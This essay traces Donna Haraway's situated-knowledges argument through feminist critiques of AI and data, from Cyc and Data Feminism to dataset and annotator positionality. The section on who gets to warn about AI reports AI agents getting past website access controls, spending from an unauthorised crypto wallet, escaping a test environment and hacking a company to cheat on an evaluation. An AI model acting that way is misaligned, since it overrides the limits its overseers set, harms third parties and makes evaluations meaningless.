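# Donna Haraway's influence on feminist and critical AI ethics and data studies

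## What did Haraway argue about objectivity?

Donna Haraway is an American historian and theorist of science who writes about biology, technology and gender. Feminist critics of data and artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn mainly on two of her ideas. The first is the cyborg, the half-organism, half-machine of her 1985 "Manifesto for Cyborgs". The second is situated knowledges, her thesis that every account of the world comes from a particular place and body and can be objective only if the person giving it is accountable for that position.

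The thesis came out of an argument among feminists about science. They had found it fairly easy to show bias in research, but harder to decide whether to give up the word "objectivity" or claim a better version of it. The philosopher Sandra Harding laid out the options in *The Science Question in Feminism*. Haraway commented on that book at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in March 1987, then expanded her commentary into *Situated Knowledges* (1988), an essay in the journal *Feminist Studies*.

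### Two positions she rejects

Textbooks on scientific method describe an observer whose identity does not affect the observation, so that anyone would get the same result. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called a standpoint stripped of everything particular to the observer the "view from nowhere". Haraway called the claim to see everything from no particular position the "god trick". She does not cite Nagel, but later readers pair the two. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) cite both for the same idea in *Abstracted Away*, an account of their estrangement from AI research.

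Haraway's complaint is largely that only some people are treated as having no position. In the societies she has in mind, white men can pass as unmarked, while other people are "not allowed not to have a body" and so are suspected of bias before they make any argument. She adds that working scientists know better than to act on the textbook doctrine of objectivity, and that only non-scientists and a few trusting philosophers do so.

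Strong social constructionists in the sociology of science took the opposite position. They held that scientific facts are products of persuasion, and that every line between insiders and outsiders to knowledge is a move in a power struggle. This view had appealed to Haraway because it gave feminists a way to contest hostile science at every layer. But she worried that treating physics as only text would give feminists another excuse not to learn any, and another reason to stop repairing their own cars. They would also lose the means of calling a claim about women's bodies false rather than just unwelcome.

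Haraway asks for three things at once: an account of how every knowledge claim depends on its history, a habit of examining one's own tools for making meaning, and "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She concedes that the combination is contradictory but thinks it is necessary.

### The argument from vision

Many feminists distrusted sight as a metaphor for knowledge because it suggests a detached observer looking down on things. Haraway wants to reclaim the metaphor because she thinks a close look at how eyes work undermines the idea of a detached observer. A dog has no fovea, the small central patch of the retina that gives humans sharp sight, and few cells for colour, but it has a great deal of neural tissue for smell. An insect sees through compound eyes. A probe near Jupiter sends back digital signals, which people on Earth turn into colour photographs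 for coffee-table books. Like human eyes, each of these picks up some things, misses others, and converts what it picks up into another form, so none of them records the world passively.

The essay's list of technologies for seeing runs from sonography and electron microscopes to satellite surveillance, and already includes "artificial intelligence-linked graphic manipulation systems". Haraway does not discuss that item, and it would be a stretch to call the essay a work about AI. Its inclusion is still informative because she groups it with instruments that extend sight so far that it appears to have no limit. In her view, these instruments turn the god trick from a myth into ordinary practice. Her example is the National Geographic Society's centenary volume, which closes with paired chapters on outer and inner space. Those chapters present images of planets reassembled from radio signals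 and of immune cells taken by electron microscope as both plain records of what exists and heroic feats of engineering.

That all seeing is partial refutes the claim to see everything, but Haraway needs a further premise, about responsibility, to show that partial seeing can be objective. Researchers who state where they made a claim, with what instruments and for what purpose, give others something to check and somebody to question. She calls claims made as if from nowhere "irresponsible" in the literal sense, meaning that nobody can call their makers to account. She therefore concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", since objectivity consists in being answerable for how one has learned to see. Her idea of embodiment includes technology as well as flesh, which later let other writers ask about the position of a dataset or a model.

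### What partial perspective does not license

Haraway attaches conditions to her claim that all knowledge comes from somewhere, but quotations of the essay tend to leave them out.

Haraway argues that relativism is a god trick, just as total vision is, because it is "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". A relativist who declares all positions equal in effect claims to see them all from above, and excuses everyone from defending any of them.

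Haraway thinks the view from below is usually better, because people on the receiving end of power know something about how the powerful leave themselves out of their own accounts, and are the least likely to deny that knowledge involves interpretation. But she warns against romanticising the vision of the less powerful, or appropriating it while claiming to see from their position. She argues that their views are not "innocent" and need the same critical examination as anyone's, and that seeing from below takes at least as much skill as running a laboratory instrument.

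Haraway argues that being a woman, a labourer or a colonised person does not by itself give someone the skill to see critically from that position, because people lack direct access even to themselves. She writes, "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science; critical positioning does." She is also wary of the search for a perfect oppressed subject who would see everything that matters, a role she thinks Western feminists sometimes gave to an imagined "Third World Woman".

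Finally, Haraway argues that partial views do not add up to a complete one. She opposes wholes made by "summing and subsuming parts", and an average of many viewpoints would seem to be such a whole, since it belongs to no one and no one answers for it. She wants connection instead, through translation between communities that differ in power, with the translation always open to challenge. In her account, translation becomes reductionism when one group enforces its language as the standard for all the others, which she compares to what money does in a market.

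### Standpoint theory and strong objectivity

These conditions separate Haraway from standpoint theory, the view that social position shapes what people can know and that marginalised groups can gain an advantage in knowing some things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* adds a rule of method, that research on power relations should begin with the lives of the marginalised. For a comparison with Haraway the most useful statement comes from two philosophers, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, who break the theory into three theses:

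- The situated knowledge thesis: what individuals are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
- The achievement thesis: a standpoint is a set of concepts, skills and habits of attention that people develop by reflecting together on oppression and resisting it. Nobody is born with one.
- The epistemic advantage thesis: a standpoint achieved in this way can give better access to knowledge, at least on some subjects.

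Their example is a Black woman in the United States who has the relevant standpoint and can therefore recognise that the seemingly flattering label "Strong Black Woman" may work as a harmful stereotype.

Haraway holds something like the situated knowledge thesis, though she uses the term more broadly. The thesis concerns who is well placed to know what, while she is explaining what objectivity is. She also comes close to the achievement thesis, since she insists that people have to learn to see from below. She differs on how much a standpoint can establish. Fazelpour and Fleisher allow outsiders to acquire a standpoint if they take part in the group's own inquiry. Haraway doubts that anyone, member or outsider, can fully occupy one, because gender, race, nation and class divide each person in several ways at once. She writes that there is "no single feminist standpoint" because the maps would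 need too many dimensions. An advantaged position gives people a good reason to look from there, but it doesn't guarantee that what they report is correct.

The gap between Haraway and the standpoint theorists can be overstated. She endorsed their goal of "engaged, accountable positioning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, situated knowledge is the field's central concept, and its standpoint, postmodernist and empiricist branches have converged over time.

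Harding developed the term "strong objectivity" in the early 1990s, so Haraway's 1988 essay cannot be a reply to it. Harding proposes that research becomes more objective when it examines the researchers' own background assumptions, which makes objectivity a matter of degree and gives scientists a programme for increasing it. Haraway offers no scale of objectivity and not much of a programme. She is also less hopeful that politics will improve science. Harding credited movements of social revolution with the greatest improvements in science, but Haraway wished Harding had remembered that social and scientific revolutions have not always been liberating.

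### The charge of relativism

If every account is partial, it is unclear why anyone should prefer a feminist account to the one it replaced. Even sympathetic readers saw this problem. In *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, Adam and Furnival (1995) class Haraway as a feminist postmodernist and warn that pluralism about knowledge, without political commitments, leads to the "anything goes" of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. They propose that feminists embrace relativism and keep their politics. Haraway rejects relativism even when it is combined with political commitment.

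Haraway replies in part that relativism is itself a god trick. She also asks researchers to picture the object of knowledge as an active party to a conversation, able to surprise and even hoodwink them, so not every account of it will survive. Her example is primatology. Over the preceding two decades, primatologists, many of them women, had redescribed female primates as active in every respect, and she thinks claims of biological determinism could never be the same afterwards. She considers the new picture open to contest rather than simply true, and says that no doctrine of representation or discovery "guarantees anything".

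This answers the crude form of the objection, but it gives little help when two people disagree and both are located, self-critical and willing to answer for their views. Haraway forbids only "the god trick", which neither has committed. The closest the essay comes to a positive test is its instruction to seek out perspectives that promise knowledge for building worlds "less organized by axes of domination". It fails as a tie-breaker because Haraway herself says that nobody can know such perspectives in advance, and because a belief may serve liberation and still be false.

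Other philosophers have supplied some of what is missing. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on a procedural idea of objectivity, in which people with different values and background beliefs criticise one another's views through a structured process. They treat disagreement as evidence about how confident people should be, and they give more weight to a conclusion when people reach it by different reasoning than when they reason alike. A group can use these rules to weigh conflicting views, though the rules will not resolve every conflict.

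### Alison Adam and Cyc

In the 1990s Alison Adam, a computing researcher at Manchester, made the first sustained use of feminist epistemology to criticize AI, in a series of articles and then a book, *Artificial Knowing* (1998). Her main target was Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat founded in 1984. Expert systems at the time were brittle, so a medical program might ask a male patient whether he was pregnant. Lenat's solution was to have engineers write down, rule by rule, the common sense that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have, such as the fact that if a person is in Manchester, their left foot is too.

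Adam and Furnival describe how Cyc's builders used tags to handle disagreement between people. Entries tagged as beliefs recorded minority opinions, while untagged entries counted as knowledge and belonged to a world the builders named "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Yet Lenat and his co-author R. V. Guha also presented the contents of that world as a consensus shared by everyone, whether professor, waitress or six-year-old child. In practice, the engineers' outlook became the default and differing views were recorded as beliefs, which put the engineers in a position very close to that of the observer whom Haraway calls unmarked.

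Keyes and Creel (2022) recount in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* that Cyc included a rule that an American driver going less than five miles an hour over the limit is unlikely to get a speeding ticket. Adam objected that the chances depend on the car and on the driver's gender, age and race. The rule may well have matched the experience of the people who entered it. Cyc could store rival theories, but only where its engineers judged them to be of similar intellectual standing, as with schools of economics. Adam made a related criticism of Soar, Allen Newell's problem-solving system, whose general model of human reasoning came from experiments on a small group of young men, nearly all college students.

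The speeding rule is good evidence for her point about default knowers. There is less evidence for the more serious charge. Adam and Furnival suggest that Cyc could come to contain, untagged and unquestioned, rules about how women or people of different races ought to behave, but they give no example of such a rule. They also built a prototype adviser on British sex discrimination law, which retrieves past cases similar to the user's and leaves her to judge whether to proceed. They lacked the time and resources to test it on a wider population.

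Haraway influenced Adam less than the resemblance between their work suggests. The argument about Cyc comes from the philosopher Lorraine Code, who criticised the standard formula "S knows that p" for treating S as though it could be anybody. Adam and Furnival build on Code throughout and cite Haraway only in passing. Adam (1995), in *A Feminist Critique of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Code and Harding among her references but not Haraway, and the chapter on Cyc and Soar in her book, *The Knowing Subject in AI*, also starts from "S knows that p". The publisher's description of the book does name Haraway as a source, together with Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers. Haraway's influence is more likely to appear in the last chapter, on feminist AI projects and "cyberfutures", than in the pages on Cyc.

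Haraway's vocabulary is easier to recognize in the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's work on the design of workplace technology. Suchman (1993) contrasted the view from nowhere with what she called "located accountability". *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (Suchman, 2000) explicitly drew on then-recent feminist reconstructions of objectivity as a guide to how people might build and use machines.

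## How does Data Feminism use her argument?

*Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020) brought Haraway's account of objectivity to people who make datasets and charts for a living. D'Ignazio and Klein built the book around seven principles: examine power, challenge power, elevate emotion and embodiment, rethink binaries and hierarchies, embrace pluralism, consider context, and make labour visible.

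### The god trick in a bar chart

D'Ignazio and Klein draw on Haraway in several chapters, but most in the third, on emotion and embodiment. They begin it with an animation by the design firm Periscopic about people who died by gunfire in the United States in 2013. A curved line rises from the left of the screen, labeled with the name of a man killed at 29, then continues to 93, the age he might have reached. More lines follow, faster and faster, while a counter adds up the "stolen years". The final totals are 11,419 people and 502,025 years, or about 44 years each.

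Alberto Cairo, who writes about visualisation, worried that a general audience would not realise that professionals had shaped the data to support a cause. The usual advice in the field supported his concern. Edward Tufte, its best-known authority, had told designers to use ink only for the data, because decoration appeals to feeling.

D'Ignazio and Klein reply that plain charts persuade too. The *New York Times* charted the September 2012 jobs report in two ways. The version from the Democrats' point of view had a thick arrow pointing down to show unemployment falling. The Republican version had a filled area and a reference line at 8 per cent to show how long unemployment had stayed high. Both were accurate, and either would have looked neutral if printed alone. The sociologist Helen Kennedy and colleagues found four conventions that make a chart look factual: a flat viewpoint, a clean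 layout, geometric shapes and a source line at the bottom.

Data Feminism applies Haraway's idea of the god trick, the illusion of seeing everything from no particular position, to data visualisation. A clean chart creates this illusion by hiding the people who made it and the choices they made. D'Ignazio and Klein write that Haraway described data visualisation "in particular" as the god trick, but she was writing about scanners, microscopes and satellites. Their extension of her argument is fair, because a chart-maker selects and converts information much as the engineers of a space probe do.

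Their case for emotion is weaker than their case against neutrality. They compare Periscopic's animation with a *Washington Post* bar chart. They discuss the chart as one of deaths, but their caption describes it as a count of "active shooter" incidents from 2000 to 2015. The two graphics differ in subject as well as style, so the comparison can't isolate what emotion adds. The animation's most affecting number, the years of life lost, is an estimate, since nobody knows how long the victims would have lived. Periscopic draws those years in grey and explains its statistical method on the site. By Haraway's standard that counts in the animation's favour, because readers can see where the estimate came from and whom to question about it.

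D'Ignazio and Klein also do not want designers to give up the view from above. They praise a map of Indigenous place names in Canada by Margaret Pearce, a cartographer and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation. Pearce left out the provincial borders but copied the paper size, fold, scale and projection of the government's official map to claim the same authority. She asked permission for every name and respected the wishes of communities that did not want to share a translation. D'Ignazio and Klein call this a god trick put to good use. But Haraway objected to concealment, and a mapmaker can show a whole country without it. Pearce's map hardly seems to be a god trick, since she can say where each name came from and whom she asked.

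### A theory of power from elsewhere

Data Feminism takes a theory of knowledge from Haraway, but its account of power comes mainly from Black feminism, as its introduction states. It quotes the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group in Boston that in the late 1970s described the major systems of oppression as "interlocking". It takes the term "intersectionality" from the legal theorist Kimberlé Crenshaw, who developed it from a lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman whom the company had refused a job, sued for discrimination. The judge dismissed the case because the company employed both Black people and women, although the Black employees were men in industrial jobs and the women were white secretaries. Counting employees separately by race and by sex would also have shown no discrimination.

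The book's main explanatory idea is the "matrix of domination", from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, which divides power into four domains. D'Ignazio and Klein illustrate them with voting in the United States. The law once reserved the vote for men. Administrators used literacy tests to keep people from voting, and now use photo identification requirements. Pamphlets and other media spread ideas about who deserved a vote, and individuals encountered these barriers and ideas in daily life, sometimes from their own relatives.

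On this basis D'Ignazio and Klein propose replacing much of the vocabulary of data ethics, for example by talking about oppression instead of bias. A team looking for bias tries to find and correct a faulty dataset or a prejudiced person, whereas a team that starts from oppression has to ask how the data came to look as they do and whether anyone should build the system. Their example is PredPol, which used past crime records to tell Los Angeles police where to patrol. Police had long watched neighbourhoods of colour more closely, so predictions based on those records sent them back to the same streets. Adjusting the model would not change that history, and D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that the system should not exist.

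D'Ignazio and Klein also prefer equity to fairness. Equal treatment, as they describe it, considers only the present and so lets those who are already ahead stay there. Equity takes the past into account. In an example they borrow from the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock, MIT excluded women for decades, so an entering class that made up for history might be 90 per cent women and people of colour. A data worker who accepts this has to decide which past wrongs to count and how far back to go. D'Ignazio and Klein admit that equity is much harder to model than equality, and give no formula for it.

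Data Feminism replaces transparency with reflexivity, which means examining and taking responsibility for one's own position as well as publishing one's methods. Of the book's new terms, reflexivity is the closest to Haraway's argument. D'Ignazio and Klein introduce themselves as two straight white women with four advanced degrees and five children between them. But Haraway thought identity alone produced no knowledge, and a list of personal attributes doesn't tell a reader how those attributes affected the work. The Our Data Bodies project is a better example of reflexivity. Its researchers had set out to study data profiling, and turned to surveillance after the communities they worked with described their own problems.

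*Data Feminism* departs from Haraway when it replaces accountability with "co-liberation", meaning work that frees dominant and marginalised groups together. D'Ignazio and Klein list accountability among the concepts that "secure power", whereas Haraway holds that objectivity consists in being answerable. D'Ignazio and Klein seem to mean accountability in a narrower sense, in which someone audits a system after the damage and blames one part of it. They do not ask anyone to drop the concepts on their list, which they consider useful but inadequate alone.

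### Two datasets that misled their readers

In May 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight published a story mapping kidnappings in Nigeria. A month earlier the militant group Boko Haram had abducted schoolgirls from the town of Chibok. The international media eventually settled on a figure of 276, according to OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*. FiveThirtyEight took its numbers from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news stories around the world.

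The political scientist Erin Simpson objected on Twitter that GDELT's count of 649 kidnappings in four months was a count of news stories about kidnappings. Simpson added that the number of stories entering the database had grown exponentially, so a chart could show a rising trend even if the crime rate had not changed. Cairo, the critic of the gun-deaths animation, reproduced the tweets on his blog, The Functional Art (2014), and called news stories a poor proxy for kidnappings. According to StatsChat's *One of the things social media is good for* (2014), FiveThirtyEight then added an introduction that explained the mistakes and apologised.

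Knowing how GDELT's records were made would have prevented both errors. Simpson knew this from working on the software that turns stories into records. Reading the published documentation would not have been enough. D'Ignazio and Klein found a statement in it that the database would not include an event it already contained, which suggests one record per kidnapping. But according to a 2013 research paper, events were unique only within a given publication, so a hundred outlets covering one abduction could produce a hundred records. Simpson's correction, that each story produces one record, was therefore also slightly too simple.

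GDELT's leaders meanwhile advertised a catalogue of "human societal-scale behavior and beliefs across all countries of the world". D'Ignazio and Klein call projects that boast like this "Big Dick Data", a deliberately rude name, and say that similar claims in the 1980s led Haraway to propose situated knowledge. That account is imprecise, since she was responding to Harding and to a dispute among feminists, but GDELT's advertising fits her description of the god trick.

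Cairo arguably needed only the ordinary statistical idea of a proxy to explain the mistake, but feminism contributes more to the book's other case. Since 1990 the Clery Act has required American colleges to publish figures for crimes on campus. In 2016 three of D'Ignazio's journalism students noticed that Williams College, small and rural, appeared to have an epidemic of sexual assault, while the much larger Boston University reported strikingly few cases. They compared the figures with anonymous surveys, consulted experts and interviewed survivors, and concluded that the truth was closer to the reverse. Many colleges with high figures were spending more on support for survivors, which presumably made people more willing to come forward. Colleges also report their own numbers and have a financial interest in keeping them low. Someone who studied the spreadsheet carefully would still miss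 this unless they asked who had the power to stay silent or to silence others.

Reviewers welcomed this part of the argument. A 2021 review in *American Scientist* describes data as the product of many small choices about what to document. In *An antidote to the orthodoxy*, Birhane presents the book as a remedy for a science that treats the white, Western, male perspective as a "God's eye view" and hides the data scientist.

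### The extension to AI

Four years later, *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restated the seven principles for AI and proposed two more, on the environment and consent. Data centres consume water and electricity, and Klein and D'Ignazio expect people in poorer countries to bear more of the environmental harm while richer users get more of the benefit. Consent is missing both when people make pornographic deepfakes of women and when companies train models on photographs, artwork and posts without asking the people who made them. Feminists have criticised consent as too individual an idea, so Klein and D'Ignazio suggest looking for collective versions of it. They have not yet worded either principle as a rule, so a developer could not learn from them how much water use is too much, or who could consent on behalf of everyone whose photographs are used. Klein and D'Ignazio draw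 on ecofeminists, Indigenous feminists and theorists of sexual violence for these additions, and do not cite Haraway.

Their best example of the method is a program that classifies news articles to find those about feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. D'Ignazio designed it with activists across the Americas who keep records of these deaths. The tool was meant to save them work, but the activists refused to automate the process fully. They thought that no single definition of feminicide would hold everywhere, and they saw recording each case as a way to honour the woman who had died. The finished tool therefore helps them find articles but leaves the judgement to them.

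Like GDELT, the activists start from news reports. D'Ignazio told MIT News that they know the media's biases and know their data are incomplete. Even so, she said, their records are often more comprehensive than those of official institutions. The same kind of source that misled FiveThirtyEight is useful to the activists because they know how it is produced.

Klein and D'Ignazio report "impressive uptake" of the tool by human rights groups and contrast it with tools built without consultation, which they say lack users. They give no figures for use or accuracy, so the example is better evidence that consultation changed the design than that it made the tool work. They also acknowledge a warning from Mona Sloane and colleagues that participation can be token or come too late to affect anything.

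### Who gets to warn about AI?

Klein and D'Ignazio use situated knowledge most ambitiously in the debate over the risks of AI. They describe people in power who warn about hypothetical harms, such as AI robots developing nuclear weapons, and about moral "alignment". They contrast these people with researchers of equal technical skill whose experience as women, queer people or people of colour helped them notice harm that was already happening. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, used her own face to show how poorly facial recognition software performed, and connected the failures to its use by police.

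Their other example is LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of captioned images for training AI models. By their account, teams led by Black women documented misogyny, racism and pornography in these datasets, including images of rape, but LAION took notice and withdrew the datasets only after white researchers at Stanford had replicated the work. "Replicated" is too strong, because the studies looked for different things in different datasets. Abeba Birhane, the reviewer quoted above, and two colleagues examined LAION-400M in 2021. David Thiel's Stanford study, published in December 2023, searched the larger LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. Possessing those images is a crime, so LAION had a reason to act quickly whoever reported them. Race may well have affected whom LAION listened to, but we can't separate its effect from the law's in this case.

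The argument explains well what people notice. A developer whose face the software recognises has little occasion to discover that it fails on others. But the argument does not settle whether a warning is true. Buolamwini's finding stands because anyone, even someone no machine has ever misidentified, can run the software on a range of faces and count the errors. A forecast that people will lose control of AI systems also needs to be tested, by examining its proposed mechanism and the evidence for it. A forecaster's wealth is a reason to look for a motive, but a company can profit from making its product sound either dangerously powerful or safe. Haraway held that every view is open to criticism, including the view from below.

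Loss of control over AI is also no longer only a hypothetical harm. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June. In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. None of these incidents comes close to robots with nuclear weapons.

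These cases also show a limit to lived experience as a source of warnings, because people affected by a system cannot always see what it did. Part of the evidence was the models' written reasoning, which in some cases included doubts about whether they had permission before they went ahead. People outside OpenAI could not see those records, and the company learned of three of the four June incidents only in August or September.

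Klein and D'Ignazio could accept all of this and still defend a narrower claim about which dangers get attention. When they wrote in early 2024, police departments were already using inaccurate facial recognition. They point to the skewed gender balance among the signers of the letter calling for an AI "pause" and among the witnesses invited to testify before Congress. If the people choosing which dangers to study have mostly been safe from the existing ones, they are likely to overlook some of them. That would be a good reason to change who chooses, even if every warning about the future turned out to be right.

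### Pooling perspectives

The fifth principle, embrace pluralism, is the hardest to reconcile with Haraway's argument. D'Ignazio and Klein write that "the most complete knowledge comes from synthesizing multiple perspectives", with priority for local, Indigenous and experiential ones, and they recommend "pooling" standpoints. That sounds like adding up partial views, which Haraway warned against.

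*Data Feminism*'s best reply is its account of two groups that count evictions. The Eviction Lab at Princeton, led by the sociologist Matthew Desmond, asked the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a group of housing activists, for its data. The activists wanted to know how the lab would keep the records away from landlords. The lab instead bought lower-quality data from a real estate broker, and Desmond explained that comparing Chicago with Boston requires records in a standard form. People affiliated with the activists say the project and an allied group have found three times as many evictions in California as the lab has, and the lab says on its site that its California figures are too low.

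The lab did the kind of summing Haraway distrusted. It put local records into one standard format, which comes close to what she called reductionism, and its total missed many California evictions. The mapping project had many people make many maps, including tenants who had never made one, instead of having a single expert combine the data. If this is what D'Ignazio and Klein mean by pooling, they are asking people with different knowledge to keep working together, with those most affected in charge, and Haraway would object to little except the word "complete". The activists' method also has a drawback, because nobody can compare Chicago with Boston from a collection of local maps, and a government deciding where to send housing aid would need that comparison.

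## What does it mean to say that a dataset or a model has a position?

People who say that a dataset or a model has a position usually mean that it reflects choices like the Eviction Lab's standard format. Somebody made these choices, which suit some purposes and some people better than others and are hard to see in the finished product. These writers use the word "positionality", which first described the social and institutional position from which a person makes a judgement. Haraway's account of instruments gives some support for applying the word to things, but she required whoever holds a view to answer for it, which a spreadsheet can't do. A claim about a dataset's position is therefore most useful when it helps identify a person who could have chosen differently.

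### Datasets and their categories

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton looked for such choices in the papers that introduce computer vision datasets, which are collections of images used to train software to recognise faces or objects. They gathered about 500 datasets and analysed the publications for 114 of them. They concluded that dataset makers valued efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over positionality, and work on models over work on data. Impartiality here means roughly that the makers present a label as a plain fact about a picture and write little about who chose the categories or applied them. Because the study covers what people published, it is better evidence of what the field thought worth reporting than of how carefully each team worked.

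Even when every entry under a category is accurate, the category can also reflect a position. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) borrows an example from the sociologist Milagros Miceli and her co-authors, about online services that make people register under their real names. Asking whether the rule is biased does not address what counts as a real name, who decides, or whether the service needs the rule at all. The service has to decide what counts as a real name, and its database then stores that decision as a fact about its users.

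Filters raise the same problem. The makers of C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models, tried to remove harmful content. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that the filter also removed African-American English and text on LGBTQ subjects.

Adding missing people to a dataset is not always the remedy. *Data Feminism* named a "paradox of exposure", which Klein and D'Ignazio restate for AI. The people who stand to gain the most from being counted are also those it most endangers. Abortion in the United States is an example, though not one they use to illustrate the paradox. Good records could reveal who lacks care. But Klein and D'Ignazio write that since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, personal data have become a key legal weapon against people who seek one.

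The paradox draws attention to who will control the data after collection, though it does not settle whether to collect them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, builds language models under a licence that leaves the corpus in the care of the community whose language it is. It makes sense to speak of a dataset's position here, because someone owns that position and others can question them. The arrangement would do less for people who have no organisation to hold their data, or who would be in danger if anyone knew they belonged to the group.

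### Contribution compared with whom?

Engineers often explain a model's output with feature importance methods, which give each input a number for how much it contributed. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argue in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* that no such method is best for every purpose. They cite two user studies of SHAP, a popular method. In one study it did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and in the other its explanations matched human intuition. Someone whom a lender rejects needs a different kind of explanation, and a list of factors she cannot change does not help her.

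Designers of these methods nevertheless like to start from axioms they think any good explanation should satisfy. A common axiom requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for this case and for some baseline case. In a linear model, each input's contribution is then its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its baseline value.

An invented example, not taken from Hancox-Li and Kumar, shows how the baseline changes the contribution assigned to income. Suppose a lender scores people at 2 × income, and an applicant with an income of 5 gets a score of 10. If the average income in the comparison group is 3, income contributes 2 × (5 − 3) = +4. If the average is 6, it contributes 2 × (5 − 6) = −2. Income now looks like a drawback instead of an advantage, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both results satisfy the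 axiom, because the group's average score plus income's contribution equals 10 in each case (6 + 4 and 12 − 2). Somebody therefore has to take a position on whom to compare her with, for example everyone who applied or only people who got a loan.

Hancox-Li and Kumar find a less visible choice in how these methods treat correlated inputs. SHAP's developers recommended ignoring such correlations when the aim is to be "true to the model". They tested this advice on loan data by calculating how much an applicant could lower the predicted risk of default by moving one feature to its average. But few people can change only one thing about their finances. A new job, for example, changes both income and length of employment. The developers' method did better in this test partly because the test left out the applicant's circumstances.

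None of this makes explanations arbitrary. Once the lender states the baseline, +4 is correct and +5 is a mistake. This is close to Haraway's idea of objectivity, though the point can be made from statistics alone. Feminist epistemology contributes more to the question of who picks the baseline, and Hancox-Li and Kumar want people subject to automated decisions to help design the explanations. They also suggest charts that thwart any single authoritative reading, and mention artists who showed the categories of someone's email as changes in the shape of a plant. This fits badly with their first proposal, because although such charts might stop data scientists from trusting a chart too much, a rejected applicant needs a definite reason that she can dispute.

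### Asking annotators where they stand

To train language models to act in accordance with human values, known as alignment, companies pay annotators to rate or compare outputs. When annotators disagree, developers typically take a majority vote or an average, and the result no longer shows who held which view. Some research datasets therefore attach each annotator's age, gender or nationality to the labels. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) object in *Label from Somewhere* that these tags are fixed, while the parts of a person's background that matter change from one judgement to the next. Haraway's remark that identity alone does not produce knowledge also counts against treating the tags as explanations, since they record who an annotator is but not what she noticed.

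Arzberger and colleagues tried a different method with 30 crowd workers on Prolific, who were paid £9 an hour, and interviewed five of them afterwards. Each worker first named their ethnicity, gender and ability and noted how these had affected their life. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a luxury skincare product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had struck them as fair or unfair and recorded which parts of their background had shaped each reaction. The task took 32 minutes on average, with a range of 10 to 67.

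One Black woman linked her objection to the job advertisement to her gender, and her objection to the skincare text to her ethnicity, because the text seemed to treat darker skin as inferior. Fixed tags would have recorded her gender and ethnicity both times, without showing which one prompted each objection. Another woman called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual speakers. She also complained that the skincare text excluded people on low incomes, but filed the comment under gender, so even the category she chose left out part of her reason. Several workers wrote down what they could not judge well, such as the needs of disabled people.

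Some participants found the questions hard to answer. A man became emotional recalling his childhood, a white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another woman hesitated until she was reassured about who would see her data. Some gave up on parts of the task, and one entered only the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as deliberate withdrawal, which may be right, but a worker in a hurry could have given the same answer.

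The study shows that annotators can give reasons of this kind when asked. It is weaker evidence that the same reasons shape ordinary labelling, because the annotators had just listed their identities and the researchers had deliberately filled the texts with cues about fairness. No comparison group skipped the exercise, so simply rereading the texts might have changed people's minds just as often. No one trained a model on the results. Arzberger and colleagues chose a rating scale that suited their interest in people's reasons, and did not aim to produce data that a developer could use directly.

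It is therefore unknown whether such labels would improve a model's behaviour, and they are expensive. At the workers' pay rate, an average session covering two texts cost about £4.80, not counting the interviews. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complicated cases. They also warn that a few personal details in combination can identify a worker, which is another instance of the paradox of exposure.

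### From model positionality to layers

The computing researchers Scott Cambo and Darren Gergle used the term "model positionality" to describe the decisions that go into building a text classifier and how the result stands in relation to the people it affects. Their technique of "annotator fingerprinting" infers annotators' outlooks from patterns in their labels, without requiring the annotators to reflect on those outlooks. Arzberger and colleagues object that this makes workers objects of prediction when they could speak for themselves.

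*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured the positions of datasets and models by calculating how closely each demographic group agreed with their labels. Volunteers on LabintheWild, a website for online experiments, labelled items that existing datasets and models had already labelled, judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable or whether a text was hateful. The study collected 16,299 judgements on 600 items from 1,096 people in 87 countries. Agreement was highest among Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and lowest among non-binary people and people whose first language was not English.

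These figures show whose judgements a system's judgements resemble, but not that the system judges as those people do or that those people are wrong. The method also depends on the fixed demographic categories that Arzberger and colleagues criticise, which are hard to avoid because comparing groups requires sorting people into them first. Haraway's warning applies to what a researcher infers from the tag. The systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

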